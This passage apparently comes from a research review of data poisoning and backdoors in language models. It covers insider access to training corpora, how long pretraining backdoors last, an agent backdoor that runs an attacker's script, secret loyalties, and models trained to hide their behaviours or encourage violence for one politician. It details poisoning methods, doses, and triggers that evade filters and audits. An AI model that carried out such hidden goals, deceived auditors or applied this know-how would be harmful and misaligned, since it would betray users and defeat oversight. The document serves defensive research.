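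Banerjee and Aarne expect the threat of prosecution to deter some people. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether that law covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

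This is a serious disadvantage for the insider, but only if someone notices the tampering. ByteDance had a disrupted project to investigate, whereas a backdoor disrupts nothing until someone uses the trigger, possibly long after the insider has left. The disadvantage also depends on working logs. The Next Web reports that on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, a setting that switched off the biological-weapons filters for eleven months also stopped the system from recording which messages the filters would have flagged.

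Anthropic has been unusually open about the limits of its protections against insiders. The ASL-3 security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was meant to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, says that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The August report kept the exclusion and said that no other developer of the most advanced models meets that bar either, according to ai.rud.is.

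The standard is mainly about theft of model weights, so it is only indirect evidence about training data. But weights are among a developer's most closely guarded files. A company that doesn't expect to stop a sophisticated insider from copying them has little reason to be confident that it could stop one from adding text to a corpus.

Some of the gaps are narrowing. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also describes automated review of changes to infrastructure code. The post mentions no similar cut in access to training corpora.

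By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks during training, faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. The flagged problems were quality faults, not sabotage, but a malicious environment would have gone through the same overloaded checks.

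Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, discussing use by governments, says that the company has seen no successful example of an adversary planting a backdoor and thinks such an attack is unlikely to succeed. But it adds that limited visibility into government use makes it hard to be confident that testing would catch a backdoor. That same month, NDTV (2026) quoted Anthropic as expecting backdoors from intentional data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". If so, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

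Other developers may be better or worse prepared, and the public has little way to tell. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to protect against insider threats. But Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report the details of their defences to regulators in confidence, because publishing them would also help a malicious insider.

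## Which text behaviours has pretraining poisoning produced, and do they survive later training?

A backdoor planted in pretraining must survive post-training to affect users. The runs in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor stopped at the end of pretraining, so they don't show whether it would survive. Zhang and colleagues ran the first systematic test by pretraining models on poisoned text, then using clean data to turn them into chat assistants.

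The main tests used the 0.1% poisoning rate and the models of up to 7 billion parameters described earlier. The poisoned documents were short conversations in the chat templates of five existing assistants. A chat template is the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The team assumed that an attacker wouldn't know the target's template, so it later used one that wasn't among the five. For post-training, the team fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO).

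Each attack had its own set of models. Three were backdoors: one made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat its prompt, and one made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product or false claim over another. The team called an attack persistent if the poisoned models still differed measurably from clean ones after post-training. By that fairly loose standard, every attack persisted except the one meant to make models comply with harmful requests.

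### Gibberish

Gibberish is the easiest behaviour to teach, and it also survives later training. Zhang and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning and DPO, poisoned models produced gibberish in up to 100% of single responses to triggered prompts. They counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate model exceeded 100. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones. A poisoning rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect mentioned earlier at 0.001% also survived post-training.

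Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reproduced the gibberish backdoor in a longer training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, or about 140 tokens per parameter, compared with about 14 for Zhang's largest model. Poison made up 0.01% of the tokens, and the same run contained nine other experiments. The backdoor still worked, which is some evidence that training far past the compute-optimal point doesn't prevent it. But they tested the model before any post-training, so their result doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive it.

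### Switching language

Switching language is harder, because the text after the trigger has to stay coherent. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of English-French models, describes the largest pretraining demonstration. The models' developers planted harmless backdoors for other researchers to study. One trigger switches the output from English to French and another from English to German, and each had 25,600 poisoned samples. The 24-billion-parameter model switched to French in 99.3% of tests and to German in 99.0%. This shows that a large model can learn the behaviour in a real training run. It doesn't show how few poisoned samples would be enough, because each trigger had about a hundred times as many as the 250-document runs.

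Souly and colleagues tested whether post-training removes a language-switching backdoor, using a simplified substitute for safety training that they call simulated alignment. Answering in German stood in for bad behaviour, and each corrective example paired a German question with an English answer.

The researchers poisoned two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one with 90 examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180, then trained them on corrective examples. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples sharply weakened the backdoor. With 100 or more, the attack success rate on single generations fell below 30%, though not to zero. For the poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 corrective examples reduced the rate almost to zero, whether or not the researchers had first used 52,000 ordinary examples to teach the model to follow instructions.

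The test was easier for the defender than a real case would be. The corrective examples targeted the behaviour that the trigger produced, but a real developer doesn't know what a hidden behaviour is, and wouldn't use examples like these anyway because German speakers usually want answers in German. The training may also have masked the backdoor without removing it, since a model that has learned never to write German will pass a test for German output even if it still associates German with the trigger.

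The GPT-3.5 Turbo result is also limited as evidence about pretraining because the team planted that backdoor during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's service probably trains only a small number of weights, which could make such a backdoor easier to overwrite. They say they haven't tested whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) show that whether backdoors survive later training depends heavily on what that training targets. They planted eight backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B through continued pretraining, then trained the model for 20 more steps on about 20,000 samples. When about 200 of those samples paired one of the triggers with ordinary text, that backdoor largely disappeared. All the backdoors kept working when no samples contained a trigger.

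Teaching the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French one, which the training didn't target. Bouger and colleagues saw this kind of transfer across training stages too, in experiments that included Gaperon's pretraining backdoors. They suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. However, backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence still worked nearly every time after the team had removed other kinds.

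Twenty steps is a short test, and Souly's much longer run of clean pretraining slowly weakened the Pythia backdoor. But it also made the backdoor harder to find. Just after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected this, but weakened the response to the real trigger much more slowly.

### Revealing the prompt

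Companies often put private instructions or data in a prompt before the user's message. In this attack, the trigger makes the model repeat them. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the prompt reappeared, in order, in the best of ten responses. For comparison, they used a hand-written request to try to get clean models to reveal their prompts.

After post-training, the backdoor extracted more text from the larger poisoned models than the hand-written request did from clean models of the same size, but it did slightly worse than the request at 604 million parameters. Clean models already leak prompts when asked in the right way, so the backdoor mainly makes the leaks more reliable. Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced this attack as well, at a rate of 0.1%, again without post-training.

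### Favouring a product or claim

Zhang and colleagues used 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. In the factual comparisons, the poison always favoured the wrong answer. They wrote 50 questions for each pair, trained on 40 and kept 10 for testing. They counted a model as biased on a question if it gave the answer the poison favoured a higher probability than the opposite answer. Both the product bias and the factual bias persisted through fine-tuning and DPO.

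Graf and colleagues ran a similar test on smaller models and found much less persistence. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens were poison. Each model's poison favoured one company over one rival. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data, with no preference training. Unpoisoned models preferred the chosen company on 51% to 57% of held-out questions. The table shows how many percentage points poisoning added, averaged over three pairs of companies, with the share of the effect that remained after fine-tuning in brackets.

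| Model | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | After | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 18.6 | 7.4 (40%) | 3.0 | 1.8 (60%) |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 (28%) | 4.7 | 3.1 (66%) |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 (25%) | 6.5 | 4.2 (65%) |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 (4%) | 11.1 | 1.5 (14%) |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 (14%) | 11.2 | 2.3 (21%) |

At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, and the two largest kept under 15%. The pattern is less regular at the lowest rate, where the three smallest models all kept 60% or more. The remaining effects in the two largest models are small enough to be mostly noise. In the 709-million-parameter model, for example, 0.01% poison left a bigger effect after fine-tuning (2.7 points) than 0.1% (0.9 points).

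Before fine-tuning, poisoning at a rate of 0.001% had a greater effect on larger models. The larger models also trained on more text, so the same rate gave the largest model about twenty times as much poison as the smallest. The trend therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are more susceptible.

Graf and colleagues also compared three text formats: one labelled the speakers as user and assistant, one used question and answer labels, and one had no labels, which makes it the hardest to filter. At 0.1% poison, all three added 17 to 21 points before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the two labelled formats still added a little over 2 points in the largest model, and the unlabelled one added nothing. In the smallest model, however, the unlabelled format's effect lasted best, so it isn't clear that the effect fades faster when the text is harder to filter.

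Both teams measured bias by comparing the probabilities of prepared answers, which poorly predicts what a model will do. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight models on false statements about capital cities. In direct comparisons, the models then preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked the models several questions, each about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and used a fixed rule to pick one city from the answers. This method picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after training on true statements.

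Some models showed the opposite mismatch. They still preferred the true capital in a direct comparison, but their answers led to the false one more often than before. Zhang's results may therefore overstate how often users would see the bias, and Graf's small remaining effects don't prove that the bias is gone.

### Answering requests the model should refuse

Researchers can measure this backdoor only after post-training has taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Before that, the model continues a harmful request with whatever text is likely to come next, often a harmful answer, with or without the trigger. Souly and colleagues point out that this makes the backdoor expensive to study. Researchers can't follow its progress during pretraining, and every test requires a full pretraining run followed by instruction and safety training.

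Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data with conversations in which the assistant complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger. After post-training, they found no consistent evidence that the trigger made poisoned models less safe than clean ones, but the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when it was present. The team suggests that its models, which had only 5% of the usual training for their type, may have been too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. A more capable model might comply with such requests when the trigger is present.

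Another possible reason is that the model has little to learn from the trigger during pretraining. A harmful answer is already a likely continuation of a harmful request, so the trigger hardly improves the prediction. A sudden run of random characters, by contrast, is almost impossible to predict without the trigger.

The behaviour can also fade after a model has learned it well. In one fine-tuning test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start and followed them with harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the backdoor had almost disappeared, even though none contained a harmful request.

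Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training could leave backdoors in place, especially in larger models. But they planted those backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models on large amounts of poisoned data, which gives an attacker far more influence than poisoning a small share of a pretraining corpus.

### Why do the results differ?

| Behaviour | Result after clean post-training | Largest model pretrained on poison and then post-trained |
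|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Persists, in up to 100% of triggered responses | 7 billion parameters |
| Switching language | Nearly disappears after training aimed at it | 6.9 billion |
| Revealing the prompt | Persists, and is stronger in larger models | 7 billion |
| Favouring a product or claim | Persists in Zhang's models but mostly fades in Graf's larger ones | 7 billion |
| Answering requests the model should refuse | No measurable increase in unsafe answers | 7 billion |

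Later training may mainly remove behaviour it contradicts, which would explain part of this pattern. Clean post-training data doesn't contain the trigger, so it does little to stop the model from producing gibberish or repeating its prompt when the trigger appears. Safety training, however, includes harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse them. Souly's corrective examples likewise directly contradicted German answers.

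Product preferences don't fit this explanation. Neither Zhang's nor Graf's post-training was designed to correct them, yet they faded in Graf's larger models. The poison may be part of the reason. Zhang's contained 4,000 different questions, whereas each of Graf's models was trained on only 40. At the highest poisoning rate, each question would have been repeated roughly 25,000 times in training Graf's largest model, which may have taught it the wording more than a lasting preference. The fine-tuning data also differed. Graf's experiments didn't use DPO, but that probably doesn't explain the fading, since an extra stage of clean training should weaken a bias if it has any effect.

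Model size doesn't consistently predict persistence either. Product preferences faded more in Graf's larger models, but prompt leakage was stronger in Zhang's larger ones. The harmful agent commands covered in the next section also became more common with size, and Hu and colleagues found that they survived fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. These experiments didn't test whether any of the text behaviours above survive reinforcement learning.

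It is also uncertain how much poison is needed for a behaviour to survive post-training. The smallest amount that clearly worked for gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' tests was one million tokens, a little over twice the text in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. A few hundred documents might therefore be enough for gibberish to persist, but Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 250-document models. Zhang and colleagues tested prompt-revealing with only one amount, 100 million poisoned tokens, so their results don't show whether a much smaller amount would work.

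## Can poisoned pretraining data produce harmful actions or hidden goals?

The backdoors described so far produce text for someone to read, but a backdoored agent can damage a user's machine directly because the software around it runs the commands it writes. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues showed that poisoning only the pretraining data can make an agent issue a harmful command, and that this backdoor can survive clean post-training.

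The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. Each model trained on the same 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. In the main runs, 0.1% of the tokens came from trigger documents scattered at random through the data. These documents taught the models to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command is fixed, but the attacker can change the script at any time, even after the developer has released the model.

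The team then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, which does tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Fine-tuning used about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them terminal tasks. Preference training used about 9,400 pairs of answers chosen for safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 automatically graded terminal tasks.

To test the agents, the team prepared about 1,000 new requests for each trigger, generated 32 responses to each, and searched the responses for the command. An AI judge rated over 93% of a sample of these commands as able to download and run the script.

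### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. The first is a made-up conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The team formatted these conversations with 32 public chat templates, none of which matched the one used in post-training. The second is ordinary prose, such as a manual page, a changelog or a forum answer, that mentions in passing that the trigger calls for the command.

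They also compared two triggers. One is a string that almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read. The other is any file path that contains a particular company's name. A user at that company might type such a path without help from the attacker.

Stated rules worked far better than demonstrations. The tests sampled 32 responses per request from the 4-billion-parameter agent after all post-training. With the ordinary trigger, the agent produced the command at least once for 92.7% of requests if the poison stated the rule, and for 3.2% if the poison demonstrated it. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. This makes defense harder, because a filter can detect chat transcripts in web text much more easily than one false statement in a plausible manual.

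The proposed explanation is that a model learns a pattern of response from dialogues, which later chat training overwrites. It learns something more like a fact from prose, and clean post-training data is unlikely to contradict that fact. Hu and colleagues didn't test this directly. The prose documents also came in 50 writing styles and the dialogues in only 20, so greater variety may explain part of the difference.

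### How often does the command appear?

The table gives results for stated rules at 0.1% poison, averaged over three training runs. In the middle columns, a request counts as a success if any of its 32 responses contains the command. The last column gives the share of individual responses that contain it.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single responses, after reinforcement learning |
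|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

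Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts succeeds, because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This measure is reasonable for judging the risk across many users. For one user making one request, the relevant figures for the largest model are 50.9% and 1.8%.

The rare-string successes were also concentrated in a few requests. Only 10.5% of requests produced the command at least once in 32 tries, and those requests produced it in about 17% of responses on average. If every request had the same 1.8% chance per response, about 44% would have produced the command at least once.

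The backdoor is mostly invisible right after pretraining, when the model hasn't yet learned the chat format. Fine-tuning on clean data teaches the model that format, and the backdoor then appears. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore miss the backdoor even with the right trigger. Capability tests wouldn't reveal it either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

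Results also varied a lot between runs that differed only in random seed. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the three final rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

The gap between the two triggers is probably due in part to the requests they were tested with. The ordinary-trigger requests asked for help with setting something up, where downloading and running a script is often a normal step. The rare-string requests were unrelated tasks, from which Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded downloads and installations. Without a trigger, poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses, but the controls described in the paper don't include setup requests with unrelated paths. Some of the 92.7% could therefore be a reaction to setup requests in general. The path doesn't have to be one from the poisoned documents, though, since new paths worked equally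 well.

### How many documents did it take?

To find out how little poisoned data was enough, the team trained more 4-billion-parameter models with stated rules and the rare string. Each row below shows one run, measured after reinforcement learning.

| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Any of 32 responses | Single responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
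| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The figure of 500,000 documents is calculated from percentages. If 2,500 documents make up 0.0005% of the corpus, then 0.1% is 200 times as many. This is consistent with how the team generated the documents, since 10,000 topics in 50 styles give 500,000 combinations.

Strikingly, a trace of the backdoor survived the whole pipeline even at the lowest poisoning rate. But it worked on only about 14 requests in 1,000 (1.4%), with 32 chances at each. That is also higher than the result with 20 times as much poison, a difference the team attributes to noise.

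The five runs in which 250 documents produced no harmful commands used the ordinary trigger at all three sizes and the rare string at the two smaller ones. In an earlier study, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents are enough, but those documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The ones used by Hu and colleagues average about 200, so 250 of them contain only about an eighth as much text.

The 2,500-document runs are a fairer comparison because they contain about as much poisoned text as the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish. Models in these runs produced a harmful command for at most 1.4% of requests, and the smaller models did so for 0.1% or fewer. However, these tests came after post-training, while the gibberish tests came before it. Even so, the 250-document result is poor evidence about complex behaviour in a finished agent.

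It is still unknown how many documents a reliable attack needs. Hu and colleagues had the most success with a 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary trigger, but they tested that combination with only two amounts, about 500,000 documents and 250, so the minimum could lie anywhere between them.

Single runs can't narrow the uncertainty much. One 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 rare-string documents, reached 20.8%. Three models of the same size, trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents, reached only 0.3% to 9.4%.

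### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

In the main runs, the final success rate rose with model size for both triggers. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for company preferences, where larger models kept a smaller share of the effect through fine-tuning. This kind of attack becomes more dangerous as models grow if the first pattern holds for the largest commercial models, but post-training removes more of the effect if the second pattern does.

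The two results conflict less than they seem to. Graf and colleagues' largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, so the two size ranges barely overlap. The measures also differ, because a retained share is calculated from a starting level, and Hu and colleagues' backdoor hardly shows before fine-tuning. In all three model sizes, the ordinary-trigger backdoor stayed roughly steady once it had appeared, so the stronger backdoor in larger models doesn't mean they forgot less.

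Several differences between the experiments could explain what conflict remains, though nobody has tested any of these explanations:

- Writing an exact command at the right point in an agent's reply takes some skill, and the smallest model may lack it. Giving one prepared answer a higher probability than another takes much less.
- The company preferences had no trigger, so ordinary chat data could weaken them more than it weakens a triggered command, and larger models may learn more from that data.
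- Hu and colleagues used far more varied text than Graf and colleagues, whose larger models may have been especially prone to memorising the repeated questions.
- Hu and colleagues trained every size on 100 billion tokens, which is about 170 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at about 40. In the agent experiments, size therefore changes together with relative training length.

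The first explanation seems the most likely to matter, since a backdoor can't make a model do something it is unable to do. Researchers would need to plant both behaviours in the same models to settle the question. Until then, extrapolating from models with 4 billion parameters to commercial ones is a guess, although Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable.

Their backdoor is also limited because it only reproduces one memorised command. They did not test commands that adapt to the machine, or subtle flaws tailored to the code an agent is editing. Those would require the model to use its own judgement to pursue an attacker's aim.

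### What is a secret loyalty?

Banerjee and Aarne rank the ways to make a model serve an attacker from least to most sophisticated. Systematic bias is the simplest, followed by basic backdoors. The last is a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model schemes for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger.

Kwon and colleagues use a wider definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. According to the summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and hasn't disclosed this. Loyalties vary in how broad the conditions that activate them are, from a narrow trigger to the model's own reading of the situation, and in how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do, from one fixed action to whatever it judges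 useful.

The harmful command in Hu and colleagues' experiment is near the narrow end of both scales, while the sophisticated loyalty Banerjee and Aarne describe is at the broad end. Banerjee and Aarne think the difference depends mainly on how capable the model is, and suggest that poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias might make a more capable one scheme. They judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency to scheme but might gain them soon.

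Before any experiment on secret loyalties, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) listed them among the ways AI could help a small group seize power. Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior looks like loyalty, but it counts as a secret loyalty only if somebody intended it and concealed it.

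### Research models with hidden objectives

Researchers study these threats by deliberately building them into models. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which targets the bad behaviour directly, did not reliably remove the backdoor. In some cases, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find because the models got better at telling the real trigger from near misses.

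The *Sleeper Agents* team planted its backdoors through fine-tuning, so the paper is better evidence about removing a backdoor than about creating one with a small amount of pretraining text.

Later work often uses synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers have a language model write thousands of articles, papers and posts that all assume the same claim is true, then train the target model to predict this text, as in pretraining. They call the result a belief, meaning that the model answers, and sometimes acts, as if the claim were true. Hu and colleagues got the idea for their stated rules from this method.

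*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that consistency between the documents and direct reinforcement of the claim matter most, while how credible the documents look matters less. A developer therefore can't count on a model to discount a false claim that comes from unconvincing sources.

Researchers have used a lot of text with this method. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each belief. The recipe in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages about 16,500 documents per fact. These are the amounts researchers chose, not the minimum needed.

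An implanted belief also doesn't always shape behaviour as intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting flaws in a task's grading as compatible with good behaviour. This training was meant to stop a model that learns to cheat this way from becoming misaligned more generally, but it didn't work.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of models with hidden behaviours. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been through post-training, and each version has one of 14 behaviours. Some favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and others hide messages in their output when they appear to be writing training data for other models. The team trained each version on either 40,000 synthetic documents describing its behaviour or 6,000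 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it.

The models often described their hidden behaviour when asked, so the team trained them further, on conversations, to stop doing so. Even then, the models trained on documents revealed it more readily than those trained on transcripts. The need for this second round of training is a problem for an attacker who can only add documents to pretraining.

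Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, came closest to producing a loyalty in the usual sense. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician. The models were meant to do this only for users who already held extreme views that leaned towards such acts, and to behave normally otherwise. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of suitable conversations, regardless of model size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about another politician.

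This precision depended on counterexamples, conversations in which the model should refuse. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them encouraged extreme acts in 22% of conversations without the activating views and in 19% of those about other politicians. The full training set for this goal, which depends on judging the user, had about 60,000 conversations, over 60 times as many examples as a simple backdoor needed. Under the same training set-up, a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply worked every time after fewer than 900 examples.

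Dilution again had little effect on the success rate, which stayed between 55% and 65% when Lamerton and Roger reduced the poisoned share from 12.5% to about 3% but kept the number of exposures roughly constant. But in conversations run by an automated auditor, the diluted models showed the loyalty at most 3% of the time, even when the auditor knew both the politician and the condition.

### Has pretraining poison alone produced a hidden goal?

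No published experiment has shown this. All the research models above acquired their hidden behaviour after ordinary pretraining, and most started from models that had already been post-trained. The closest pretraining experiment produced a general tendency that was not secret and involved no loyalty to anyone.

| Behaviour | Stage at which researchers planted it | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable code in a given year | Fine-tuning of a pretrained model | Examples of the behaviour |
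| Fourteen hidden behaviours, including a geopolitical loyalty | Fine-tuning after post-training, then training against disclosure | 40,000 documents or 6,000 transcripts each |
| Encouraging extreme acts that benefit one politician | Fine-tuning after post-training | About 60,000 conversations |
| A harmful command after a trigger | Pretraining only | About 500,000 short documents for a high success rate |
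| A general tendency towards misaligned choices | Pretraining and mid-training | About 5.5 billion tokens |

The last row comes from *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and gave one of them about 1% extra text on AI systems that deceive people, seek power or avoid shutdown. Each test question described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. The share of bad choices rose from 45% to 51% on questions that the added text covered and stayed at 40% on the others.

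That is a small effect for over 10,000 times as much text as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study. After post-training, the model made fewer bad choices than one trained without the extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. However, some of their models that received such documents only late in training remained worse after post-training.

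Text about well-behaved AI systems had a much larger effect, cutting bad choices from 45% to 9%, and much of the benefit remained after post-training. Pretraining text can therefore have a lasting effect on a model's general dispositions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists several other projects that mix synthetic documents into pretraining or mid-training to instil good values. An attacker would be trying to instil bad values, which post-training is designed to prevent.

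Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether poisoned pretraining data can create a sophisticated loyalty, because that may require more precise changes than such an indirect method allows. The need for counterexamples and separate concealment training supports their doubt. However, stated rules survived post-training much better than demonstrations did, and nobody has tried writing pretraining documents that describe a goal, its limits and the need to hide it.

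For now, the demonstrated way to give a model a hidden goal is to train it further after pretraining. A developer worried about secret loyalties should therefore protect fine-tuning data at least as carefully as the pretraining corpus. Insiders are the greater risk to fine-tuning data because outsiders rarely have access to it.

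## What kinds of trigger have been tested, and how visible are they?

Hu and colleagues used a rare string and a company's file path as triggers, while Lamerton and Roger's models had to judge a user's political views. A defender would have to search for these triggers in quite different ways. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, calls a backdoor "triggerless" if it responds to a topic or style, because nobody has to insert a special string. The term is misleading, since the topic or style still activates the behaviour. The table sorts triggers by what the model has to recognise.

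| What the model must recognise | What a defender could look for | Where the signal is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, rare string | Odd strings that recur across documents, or fragments of poison in the model's output | Web text is full of harmless odd strings |
| Ordinary text that is natural in some setting | A common phrase that the same unusual behaviour keeps following | Many clean documents contain the phrase too |
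| A sentence structure or writing style | Groups of documents with oddly uniform grammar or style | Each sentence is fluent, so readers and word-level filters let it through |
| A topic or date | Unequal answers about similar topics, or behaviour that changes with the date | There are too many topics to test, and ordinary data also produces slanted answers |
| A combination of conditions | Very similar documents that pair small differences with different behaviour | No single condition has any effect, and there are far more combinations than conditions |

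### Blending in or firing by accident

A rare string almost never appears in ordinary prompts, so the backdoor is unlikely to fire by accident, but the string looks strange to anyone who reads a document containing it. A natural trigger is harder to notice in a document, but the attacker risks users or testers setting off the backdoor by accident.

If a share $q$ of ordinary prompts sets off the backdoor, the chance that a test with $n$ such prompts sets it off at least once is

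$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With 1,000 prompts, the chance of setting off the backdoor at least once is about 86% if $q$ is 0.2%, but only 0.1% if $q$ is one in a million. Even then, a tester may not notice it. A sudden switch to German is obvious, but a slightly kinder description of one company looks like any other answer.

Researchers measure accidental activation in two ways. Souly and colleagues define clean accuracy as the share of prompts without the trigger for which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts that contain a similar but wrong trigger. If five of 100 such prompts still make the model switch language, near-trigger accuracy is 95%.

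Souly and colleagues used these measures to track the false reactions to trigger-like phrases described earlier. In three saved copies of Pythia trained on entirely poisoned batches, near-trigger accuracy fell while clean accuracy stayed the same. Training on clean data soon brought one copy's near-trigger accuracy back to almost 100%.

Near-trigger accuracy didn't fall in runs that mixed poisoned and clean text within each batch. An insider's documents would normally be scattered among clean ones, so a developer can't count on false reactions to near-triggers to reveal the backdoor.

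Other backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens a backdoor to a learned conditional instruction, but found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often still work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words nobody had used to plant the backdoor could also produce harmful responses.

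How far a backdoor spreads to similar phrases seems to depend on the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared two triggers planted the same way in the same model family. One also worked with many related phrases, while the other worked only with close variants of itself. A reasonable-looking set of test prompts caught every backdoor that used the first trigger but missed almost all activity from the second. High near-trigger accuracy therefore applies only to the near misses that the testers thought to include.

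### Fixed, rare strings

Most of the pretraining experiments described so far used fixed strings as triggers, including the 250-document runs, *Gaperon*, and the experiments by Bouger and colleagues with eight three-word triggers. Fixed strings are easy to insert and test, but they also give a defender something specific to search for in the corpus and the model.

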